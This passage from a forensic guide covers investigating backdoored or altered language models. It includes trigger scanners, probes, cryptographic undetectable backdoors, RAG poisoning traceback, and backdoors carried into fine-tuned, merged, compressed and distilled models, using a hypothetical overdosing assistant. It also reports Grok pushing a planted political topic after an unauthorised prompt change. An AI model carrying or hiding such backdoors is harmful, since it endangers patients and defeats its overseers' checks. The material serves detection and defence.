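2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It cuts them into short candidate phrases and scores each one.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

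The score in the third step is an average over several prompts of

γA + δH + ζD

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate phrase while processing the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. D is based on the logarithm of the probability of the model's usual answer. The other three symbols are the weights on these terms. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then writes something predictable and unlike its usual answer.

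The researchers tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed phrase, and five of six in which it made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none.

They also ran BAIT on some of the models with the fixed phrase.

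| Model family | Poisoned models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its own paper, but the comparison needs some caution. The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, and the researchers were testing BAIT as a rival method on models they had poisoned themselves.

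Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions can't use it. Its first three steps need no prior knowledge of the bad behaviour, but the fourth used one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. For the dosing assistant, somebody would have to write a test that compares doses. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the behaviour is therefore only partly true. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner, which seems fair.

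A trigger defined by topic or tone may be harder to extract than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the researchers generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting, so this was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner.

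### Reading activations on recorded requests

Investigators can also watch for the moment when a trigger takes effect by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and find how the activations differ. The probe then checks for the same difference on new prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes recognised imminent bad behaviour in deliberately backdoored models with an AUC above 0.99. Some of those probes used contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger. According to the paper, the signal may differ in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

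Hughes and colleagues had less success, finding that the internal pattern for a behaviour, such as refusal, often didn't match the pattern of the backdoor that affected it. Investigators should therefore not rely on a probe to rule out a backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed phrases switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. A feature that is active when a model gives a wrong dose may therefore not have caused the error. To find out, the investigator should remove the feature and run the same request again.

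Probes are most useful if the operator has kept full request records. Investigators can run the recorded prompts through an isolated copy of the model and read the ones that produce unusual probe results. If the backdoor has already harmed a patient, the records include a prompt that contains the trigger.

### Interpreting what the search finds

A working trigger doesn't prove that anybody planted it. Reese and colleagues report that models develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. TrojAI's researchers call these "natural trojans", and an attacker can exploit them too. Ward 9B might have treated an unusual group of patients for whom double doses were correct, and the model might have learned from their records to associate the ward with double doses.

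A clean scan is also limited evidence, because a scanner's published detection rate applies only to backdoors that resemble the ones in its test. Reese and colleagues consider detection unsolved for language models in general, because triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. BAIT got a perfect score in a TrojAI round for language models, but that round had only 12 models, and the poisoned ones all used fixed sentences as triggers and answers.

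If investigators find a backdoor, the operator should replace the model instead of repairing it. Reese and colleagues write that nobody can yet remove a backdoor reliably without damaging the model. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half the attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) from models, the success rate of a refusal backdoor fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost a quarter of their score on a general knowledge exam. When they deleted 90% of a model, a backdoor that made answers hostile became more active.

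### The proof that some backdoors stay hidden

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no search can find certain backdoors in a realistic amount of computing time, though they didn't rule out a search with unlimited time. The proof has two parts, which differ in how much the investigator can see.

A dishonest developer can make a model behave differently when an input carries a valid digital signature. An investigator who can only send the model inputs, and doesn't have the secret key, would have to forge a signature to trigger this behaviour, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The method works for any model, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who can read the weights.

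The other part of the proof concerns an investigator who has the weights and the training data. It covers only specific methods that learn from random features, in which a model transforms its input using fixed random numbers and learns how to combine the results. A dishonest developer can choose numbers that look random but contain a backdoor. This part of the proof doesn't apply to language models as they are normally trained, because training adjusts nearly all their weights, but that doesn't mean every backdoor in a language model can be found.

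Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors in classifiers exist. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than what they proved. Most attackers use simpler backdoors, and the scanners described above find many of those.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned training data can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. The attacker trains the model to recognise a trigger using labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and get a model that also recognises the trigger. The attacker therefore can't use examples to teach a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from them. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,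 no backdoor that worked for the attacker resisted reconstruction.

The defender needs those labelled examples, though, and investigators may have only one, the request that harmed a patient. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing the whole trigger rule, for example to block it, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

The result doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that hides a secret key this way. An intruder who can replace weight files could in principle do the same. Most intruders would probably find it easier to train an adapter on bad examples, which Kaneko's proof generally covers.

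### From a bad answer to the training data

If a backdoor came from training data, the examples that caused it may still be in storage. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a way to find them. The method starts from one confirmed bad answer and groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights. It then makes the model approximately forget one group and checks whether the bad answer remains. If it does, that group probably didn't cause it and is discarded. The method regroups the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can discard no more.

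In a hypothetical case with 8,000 training examples, discarding half in each round would leave 125 after six rounds, few enough for a person to read. The grouping matters because if the poisoned examples were spread over several groups, the model would still give the bad answer after forgetting one group, and the software would wrongly clear that group.

Shan and colleagues developed the method for classifiers, which are much smaller than today's language models. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same problem for models that several parties train together while keeping their data private. Applying the method to a large language model's full training data would take a huge amount of computation, because the software would have to estimate the effect of billions of documents. Fine-tuning data is more manageable. Hughes and colleagues planted their backdoors with fewer than 3,000 examples per model,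 a set small enough that an investigator could retrain the model without the suspicious examples.

Training data that a language model has memorised can speed up the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 texts from 12 poisoned models with the data used to poison them. The training examples that closely matched the most texts all contained the trigger. An investigator who has the training data could search it for passages similar to what the model writes unprompted, then retrain the model without those passages to see whether they caused the behaviour.

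### Intruder or poisoned data

Once investigators know the trigger, they can try it on every older copy of the model to find out when the backdoor appeared.

| Where the trigger works | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Only in the running model | A change on the server after approval |
| Also in the approved file, but not in the base model the developer started from | The developer's fine-tuning data, or an intruder at the developer |
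| Also in the base model | The base model's supplier, or its training data |

The first row has an exception. Chen and colleagues showed that a compiler can activate a backdoor that was dormant in the approved file. Investigators should therefore compile the approved file on a clean machine and try the trigger there before they blame an intruder.

If the backdoor was already in the approved file, the developer can retrain the model from the stored data. If the new model also doubles doses for ward 9B, the data is enough to explain the backdoor, and the access records for that data may show who added the bad examples. That person could be an intruder who broke into the data store. If the new model behaves normally, someone probably changed the weights after training or trained the model on different data.

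Text the model writes unprompted can help investigators check this last possibility. If it keeps producing dosing examples for ward 9B that appear nowhere in the approved training data, somebody may have trained it on other material. Models also invent text, so a few strange sentences are weak evidence, but many near-identical ones are hard to explain as invention.

Suppose an intruder entered the server on 3 March, but the trigger also works in a copy the operator archived on 20 February. The intruder can't have planted the backdoor during this break-in unless they also replaced the archived copy, which a separately stored hash from February would reveal.

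## Tracing a failure in a downstream system back to the model

Investigators often have only a wrong answer from a product, with no suspect server or model. The user's input, a document, a tool or the application's code could have caused the error as easily as the model, so investigators work back from the answer and rule out those causes before they blame the model's weights.

### Replaying a failure with one change at a time

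The first step is to write down exactly what counts as wrong. For the dosing assistant, this might be any dose that differs by more than 10% from the one the hospital's formula gives. Without a fixed definition, investigators may later count a borderline answer as a failure because it fits their theory.

They then use the request identifier to find the request record and rerun the request on an isolated machine. The replay should use the recorded tool results, because a live tool might return something different or place a real order for the drug.

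If the wrong answer returns, the investigators change one thing, replay the request, put that thing back and go on to the next.

| Possible cause | What to change in the replay |
|---|---|
| User input | Correct the value the nurse typed |
| Retrieved text | Remove the documents from the prompt |
| Tool | Replace the tool's result with the right one |
| Application code | Build the prompt with the previous version of the application |
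| Configuration | Restore the previous system prompt, chat template and settings |
| Routing | Send the request to a different replica |
| Weights | Load the approved weights on the same machine |

The table lists the tests roughly from quickest to slowest. Correcting an input takes seconds, whereas loading a large model onto a spare machine may take an afternoon.

One replay per change is often too few, because the same request doesn't always fail. Suppose the unchanged request gives the wrong dose in 60% of replays. After a change that has no effect, a single replay still has a 40% chance of giving the right dose. Five right answers in a row would happen by luck only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so five replays per change would be a reasonable minimum here.

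Causes can also combine. For example, a form might send pounds instead of kilograms just after an engineer has deleted the system prompt's instruction to question unlikely weights. Fixing either problem gives the right dose, so an investigator who stops at the first successful fix will miss the other. It helps to test the remaining suspected causes, and then to introduce each one into a working system to see whether it produces the failure on its own. Microsoft warns that training data, fine-tuning, user context and retrieved text can interact, and that an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect.

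### Ruling out retrieved documents

If removing all the documents corrects the answer, the investigators can put them back one at a time. This works better than removing them one at a time, because two documents may contain the same wrong dose, and removing either would leave the other.

Deleting the bad page from the document store may not end the problem, because the next search will fetch another page in its place and an attacker may have planted several. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that searches repeatedly for such pages. Given a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, it fetches the five texts that the product's own search ranks highest. A language model judges whether each text pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. RAGForensics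 removes any text that does push towards it and searches again, stopping when it has found five harmless texts.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three kinds of attack and three sets of questions. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of texts correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. A simpler method, which asks the model to explain which texts it used, missed up to a third of the planted texts. Attackers who knew how RAGForensics worked did little better. Its accuracy stayed above 97% when they added a sentence claiming that the planted text would lead to the correct answer, and above 96% when they hid the correct answer inside the text.

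All the wrong answers in those tests came from planted texts, but many real complaints will have nothing to do with documents. To identify these, Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest removing the texts the system flags and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the documents did not cause it. The method also works only if the attacker wanted one particular answer, because texts planted to produce random errors would have no clear link to the answer.

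A flagged document isn't necessarily malicious. The judge assesses only a text's effect, so it would also flag an outdated drug list that someone added in good faith. That is enough to explain the overdose, but someone still has to find out who added the page and why.

### Finding the responsible step among several agents

Some products divide a request among several agents, each of which uses a language model for part of the work. In a hypothetical version of the dosing assistant, one agent reads the child's weight from the patient record, a second looks up the dose per kilogram, a third multiplies the two, and a fourth writes the reply. The first agent reports 44 kg instead of 20 kg. The third then correctly multiplies 44 kg by 10 mg/kg and gets 440 mg.

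*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success. Changing 440 to 200 in the multiplication would fix the answer, but so would changing 44 to 20 in the first step, so the first step is decisive. Choosing the earliest such step is a convention. If the hospital had added the fourth agent to catch overdoses, it would have reason to blame that agent too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites other researchers who think the idea of a single responsible step is often ill-defined.

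Manually finding the step that caused a failure is slow. For a benchmark called Who&When, three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tested language models on the same task. On average, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2%.

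Newer models do much better. The table compares those results with *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5. The models did not have the right answer to the original task. The short logs have at most 10 steps and come from systems designed by an algorithm, while the others have up to 130 steps and come from a system designed by people.

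| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Longer logs, agent | Longer logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best 2025 result in each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive influence graphs, 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

On short logs, the best 2025 method for finding the step did worse than guessing. Even the 2026 method misses the step in about 70% of longer logs. *Structural Baselines Matter* adds that a program might score well just by learning where in a log the labelled step usually falls, so its score should be compared with that of a guess based on position alone.

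A model can also blame the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one model named the right agent in 59.8% of the longer logs but the right step in only 6.9%. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide which server to examine first, but it doesn't explain the failure.

For now, a language model is more useful for shortlisting the steps that may have caused a failure than for picking out the exact one. *DeFA* (2026) reports that models reading the log step by step found the exact step in 22% to 27% of tested cases but came within three steps in about 60%. Investigators could correct each of the seven or so steps in that range in turn, rerunning the task several times for each. This would test directly whether a step meets the definition of a decisive error, and the result wouldn't depend on the model's output.

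A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't need expert labels. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because existing methods already solve nearly all of them. Real failures may be harder to trace because they can contain several errors that nobody inserted on purpose.

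Once investigators have identified the step that went wrong, they still don't know why it did. The first agent may have misread the record because of its model, its instructions or a badly scanned page. Investigators have to use the request record for that step to go through the list of causes again.

### When all the failures come from two replicas

If the input, documents, tools and application are all sound, the remaining causes are on the operator's side. In this constructed example, pharmacists at a group of hospitals check a week of dosing answers without knowing which replica gave which answer, and find 18 wrong ones. The operator runs 20 replicas with equal shares of the traffic, and the request records show that all 18 came from replicas 4 and 11, which together handle 10% of requests.

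If the replica made no difference, each wrong answer would have a 10% chance of coming from this pair, and the chance that all 18 did would be 0.1¹⁸. But the investigators picked the pair after seeing the results, and any other pair would have looked just as suspicious. With 20 replicas there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so the chance that all the failures come from some pair is at most

190 × 0.1¹⁸ = 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶

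or about 1 in 5,000 trillion. The investigators could have tried thousands of other groupings, by time of day or by data centre, and the result would still be far too unlikely to be luck. Three wrong answers would be a different matter. The same formula then gives 0.19, which is no evidence of anything.

The calculation assumes that each wrong answer reached its replica independently. Many services use sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on one replica. If the 18 answers came from only three conversations, there were only three independent events and the limit is 0.19 again. The router may also send each hospital's requests to its own replicas, in which case one hospital with a faulty form could produce the whole pattern. Investigators should therefore count conversations and check which replicas produced the same hospitals' correct answers. If those also came mostly from replicas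 4 and 11, the pattern is only weak evidence of a fault in those replicas.

A real difference between replicas could still come from something other than the weights, such as an old system prompt, a different software version or faulty chips on both suspect machines. To test the weights, the operator copies them from the two suspect replicas to an isolated machine and replays the 18 requests, then loads the approved weights on that machine and replays the requests again. The suspect weights give the wrong dose in 17 of the 18 cases, and the approved weights give it in none.

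Only the weights changed between the two runs. If the weights didn't matter, each of those 17 requests would be equally likely to fail with either set, and the chance that all 17 fail only with the suspect set would be 0.5¹⁷, or 1 in 131,072. This establishes that the weights on replicas 4 and 11 produce the wrong dose for those 17 requests. The eighteenth may have depended on a rounding difference or had another cause, so the investigators should report it separately.

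None of this shows that an intruder was involved. The weights could differ because a file transfer broke off, a conversion went wrong, or an engineer tried a new version on two machines and forgot to remove it. If both replicas hold the same wrong file, separate damage on each machine is very unlikely, though both may have copied one damaged original. Damage also tends to scramble or blank out part of a file, whereas further training makes small changes to many weights. But those changes look the same whether an engineer or an intruder did the training. Replays can't show who wrote the file, so the investigators need other evidence, such as a storage log that records a write with a stolen credential.

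After the operator restores the approved weights, someone has to monitor the results for a period. Microsoft recommends this because a single clean test is weak evidence when a system's answers vary. If there had been 18 failures a week, one week without any is convincing evidence that the restoration worked. If the fault had caused only one failure a week on average, the operator would need three weeks without failures to reduce the probability of seeing none by chance to 5%.

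### How three faults overlapped at Anthropic

Real cases are more complicated because several faults can be active at once. In August 2025, users complained that answers from Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in how the company served its models.

| Fault | Started | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
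| The router sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A change to token selection exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

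The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Sticky routing made the fault worse for some users because their later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, while others noticed nothing.

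The compiler bug was the hardest to find. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025, the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

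This second bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution. Such a fault may disappear when investigators replay a request on a lightly loaded test machine with extra diagnostic software.

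The diagnosis took weeks for several reasons. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and the company's evaluations didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing.

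The constructed case shows why evaluations can miss a fault like this. If replicas 4 and 11 answered 4,000 dosing questions that week, only 0.45% of their answers were wrong. A test of 100 typical questions on those two replicas would find no errors about 64% of the time.

Anthropic's first explanation was correct but incomplete. In a notice that Willison quoted at the time, Anthropic attributed poor answers from Opus 4.1 between 17:30 UTC on 25 August and 02:00 UTC on 28 August to an update to the serving software. A customer whose failures fell outside those hours might have concluded that their own system was to blame, although the routing fault had been affecting Sonnet 4 for three weeks.

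A similar problem occurred in 2026 in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude lost access to the reasons for its earlier actions. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

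To users, all this looked like a model that had become less capable, but Anthropic says the API that other companies use to access its models was not affected. Two unrelated experiments hid the clearing bug from staff who tried to reproduce it, and confirming its cause took more than a week. Engineers found the effect of the system prompt by removing its lines to measure what each one did, the same method as changing one thing per replay. One test in a broader set then showed a 3% drop, although weeks of earlier testing had shown no problem.

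Both accounts come from the company responsible for the faults, but they are unusually detailed, and in them the company admits mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

### Grok's changed instructions

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other topics. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok answered a question about a picture of a dog with a long reply on the killing of white farmers. When users objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject.

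xAI, the company behind Grok, explained the cause in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

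The statement attributes the behaviour to the prompt and mentions no change to the weights. This fits what users saw. One subject suddenly appeared in unrelated conversations, as it would if every conversation started with the same new instruction, and it stopped appearing after xAI restored the old prompt. But new weights could have had the same effect, and xAI published neither the altered text nor any test comparing the two prompts. It also didn't name the person who made the change or explain how the change got past review.

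A published prompt helps outsiders check one possible cause of a model's behavior but doesn't rule out others. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that the company also steers Grok by other means, such as fine-tuning.

Two months later, Grok posted extremist messages, and xAI again found the cause outside the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company blamed a 7 July update to other code, which it did not describe as unauthorised. An ordinary update that went wrong had produced offensive political posts, as somebody's evasion of the rules had in the earlier case, so the content of a bad answer is a poor guide to whether anyone intended it.

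Explanations can also be too short to be useful. When Grok produced gibberish in August 2026, xAI acknowledged a temporary bug, according to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). An outsider can't tell from this whether the fault was in the weights, the serving software or the website.

### Whether altered weights have harmed anyone

As of October 2026, investigators appear to have traced no publicly known case of harm in a product to weights an intruder had altered on a server. The case studies in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework cover attacks through prompts, stored memory and retrieved documents, as well as the Capital One data breach. The Grok incident of May 2025 is the closest of the cases above, but it involved a prompt and, by xAI's account, the company's own review process.

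This probably reflects how much easier it is to change a prompt or plant a document than to alter weights, and it may also reflect how seldom anyone looks. To recognise altered weights, an operator needs records of which replica handled each request, an approved copy of the weights and a reason to replay old requests. Without these, the operator would probably treat a few wrong doses from two machines as ordinary model errors. An operator who did find such a case might also prefer not to publish it.

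### What a customer can show without the operator's logs

The company that sells the dosing assistant usually can't see replicas, hashes or routing, but it can still rule out its own part of the system. If its records contain the exact prompt it sent and the exact answer it received, it can show that the child's weight was right, the retrieved page was correct and the application displayed the answer unchanged. The Coalition for Secure AI makes customers responsible for prompts, context and filtering in the application, so an operator will probably ask for this evidence first.

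The company can then resend the failing prompt, and should start a new conversation each time because sticky routing might otherwise keep sending the prompt to the same replica. If 2 of 20 replicas are faulty, 30 separate conversations have a 96% chance of reaching at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). A prompt that fails in about a tenth of new conversations, and keeps failing when repeated in those conversations, suggests a fault on particular machines. The statistical tests for public interfaces can add evidence that the model has changed since an earlier date.

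Testing the same model through another route can also help. In spring 2026, a programmer who ran the same task in Claude Code and directly through Anthropic's interface might have noticed that only Claude Code had gotten worse.

Customers can learn a lot about a failure from their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had started to edit files before researching the problem and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's later account closely matched the symptoms, though it didn't confirm every claim. Such an audit can show that something changed and roughly when, but not whether the operator changed the weights, the prompt or a default setting.

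Customers can compare the times of their own failures with the operator's incident notices. Anthropic's status page for the 2025 incident, *Model output quality* (2025), for example, gives the time of each update. A match is evidence that the cause was on the operator's side, but a mismatch proves little because notices can be incomplete, as the first one in this incident was.

To get further, the customer has to ask the operator for specific things, quoting the request identifiers:

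- the replica, the hashes of the weights and adapters, and the configuration version for every failing request
- the same details for a random sample of requests that went well, and each replica's share of the customer's traffic
- all changes to software, configuration, routing and weights from a few weeks before the first failure
- a replay of the failing requests on the suspect weights and on the approved ones, with the raw outputs

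The second item is easy to forget. Without it, the customer might learn that 18 bad answers came from replicas 4 and 11 but couldn't tell whether that was significant, because those two machines might have handled all of its requests. The customer should also immediately ask the operator to stop deleting the relevant logs.

An operator that refuses to give out hashes or configuration details for security reasons could let an independent examiner see the records, run the replays, and give the customer only the results. If the operator refuses that too, the customer can report that its own system was sound and that the operator's service returned the wrong answer, but has no basis for claiming that anyone tampered with the model.

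## Following a compromised model into the models built from it

Restoring the approved weights on a server doesn't repair models that people have built from the altered ones. In a hypothetical continuation of the dosing case, the file on the bad replicas contained the ward 9B backdoor. Before anyone noticed, one developer fine-tuned it for children's hospitals and another team compressed the result. Both new models have their own names and hashes, so a search for the altered file won't find them. Investigators have to identify these descendants and then work out which inherited the backdoor.

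### How a fault travels

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained an image classifier for American traffic signs that misread a sign if it had a certain sticker on it. On signs without a sticker, the backdoor reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They then retrained the classifier to recognise Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new classifier did 25% worse on average when the sticker was present.

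A backdoor can survive retraining because examples without the trigger do little to change it, but its effect may be different afterwards. The Swedish classifier had its own list of signs, so Gu and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy rather than one particular wrong label. An investigator who tests a descendant only for doubled doses could miss a backdoor whose effect has changed in a similar way.

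For language models, fingerprinting provides indirect evidence. A developer plants a secret trigger and response in a model to recognise copies later, which is technically a backdoor with a harmless response. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists fine-tuning, merging and distillation among the things that can weaken these fingerprints. It also describes fingerprints that developers designed to survive fine-tuning, and an intruder could use the same techniques. Investigators therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has either kept or removed a backdoor.

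Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If A is the approved model, Δ the intruder's change and F the change from someone else's honest fine-tuning of A, the average of the two changed models is

½(A + Δ) + ½(A + F) = A + ½Δ + ½F

Half of the intruder's change remains. That may be enough for the trigger to work, depending on the model, so somebody has to test the model.

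Compression can also remove part of a change. In a constructed example, quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest 0.02. If an intruder raised a weight from 0.113 to 0.118, the change would disappear because both values round to 0.12, but an increase to 0.133 would survive because it rounds to 0.14. Hughes and colleagues' experiments showed that pruning, which deletes parts of a model, is no more dependable as a remedy. *PathMark* (2026) reports that a planted watermark was still about 90% readable after pruning at a rate of 25%.

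In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers and need not receive any of its weights. If those answers include doubled doses for ward 9B, the student can learn the error like anything else in its training data. A student can also pick up a trait from answers that have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first showed this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the steps:

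1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a series of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune the student on those requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes prefers cats, although its training data never mentions them. The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA fine-tuning.

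These experiments don't show that a backdoor like the one in ward 9B would spread through unrelated answers, because it is inactive until its trigger appears, whereas a love of cats can affect many answers. They still give investigators a reason to treat a student as a possible descendant of a compromised teacher if the two share a base model.

### Finding descendants in the records

A model registry may record which file each new model started from. An AI bill of materials is a more detailed, machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, training data, adapters and software. It names a model's ancestors, so to find descendants somebody has to search many such lists for the same ancestor:

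1. Note the hash of the altered file and the period when the approved name pointed to it.
2. Search all the records for that hash, whether the file served as a base model, an ingredient in a merge or a teacher.
3. Repeat the search with the hash of every model found, until no new ones appear.
4. Check storage and download logs for anyone who fetched the altered file but left no record of using it.

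The records should also name any model that helped choose the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* mentions a method that introduces a teacher's bias by selecting existing examples the teacher agrees with. The teacher writes none of the training data, so it would be missing from a list of teachers whose answers went into the data.

Public hubs rely largely on uploaders to declare which model theirs was built from, and an uploader may have reason to hide this. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe a company that fine-tunes another firm's model and, to avoid the licence terms, claims to have trained its own from scratch. They also collected 383 derived models from Hugging Face automatically, and considered the recorded parentage of these models less well verified than that of a smaller set they had partly checked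 by hand.

Records made in good faith can also be wrong. The developers of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, documented that they trained it on a version of a dataset without duplicates. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found very strong statistical evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the developers had used the version with duplicates. These cases show that some hub records contain errors, but not what share of records are wrong or missing.

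### A family of eight models

In this hypothetical example, an intruder replaced model A in the weight store with an altered copy, B, on 3 March. The operator restored A on 12 March. Investigators then used prompts that mentioned ward 9B to request 50 doses from each model they could access.

| Model | How somebody made it | Doubled doses in 50 prompts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved base model, archived on 20 February | 0 | Clear |
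| B | The intruder's altered copy of A | 50 | Affected |
| C | Fine-tuning of B on 5 March | 46 | Affected |
| D | Compression of C to 4 bits | 41 | Affected |
| E | Average of C and G | 0 | Possibly affected |
| F | Fine-tuning of A on B's answers about other subjects | 0 | Possibly affected |
| G | Fine-tuning of A on 25 February | 0 | Clear |
| H | Fine-tuning of "base version 3" by a partner on 8 March | Not tested | Possibly affected |

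A and G are clear because both existed before 3 March and their current files match hashes that the operator stored separately at the time. Passing the 50-prompt test would not have been enough to clear them. E passed it too, but a model that doubles doses in nearly 6% of its answers could still pass, and the intruder may have planted another trigger that nobody has tried.

F would be easy to overlook because a record that names only its base model, A, would not show that F learned from B's answers. B was also built from A, and subliminal learning is most consistent between models that share a base model.

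Whether this intrusion affected H depends on which file the partner downloaded as "base version 3". That name pointed to A until 3 March and to B from then until 12 March, so H is unaffected if the partner downloaded the file in February. The storage log may show which file the partner downloaded and when, and a hash in the partner's own records would confirm which file it was.

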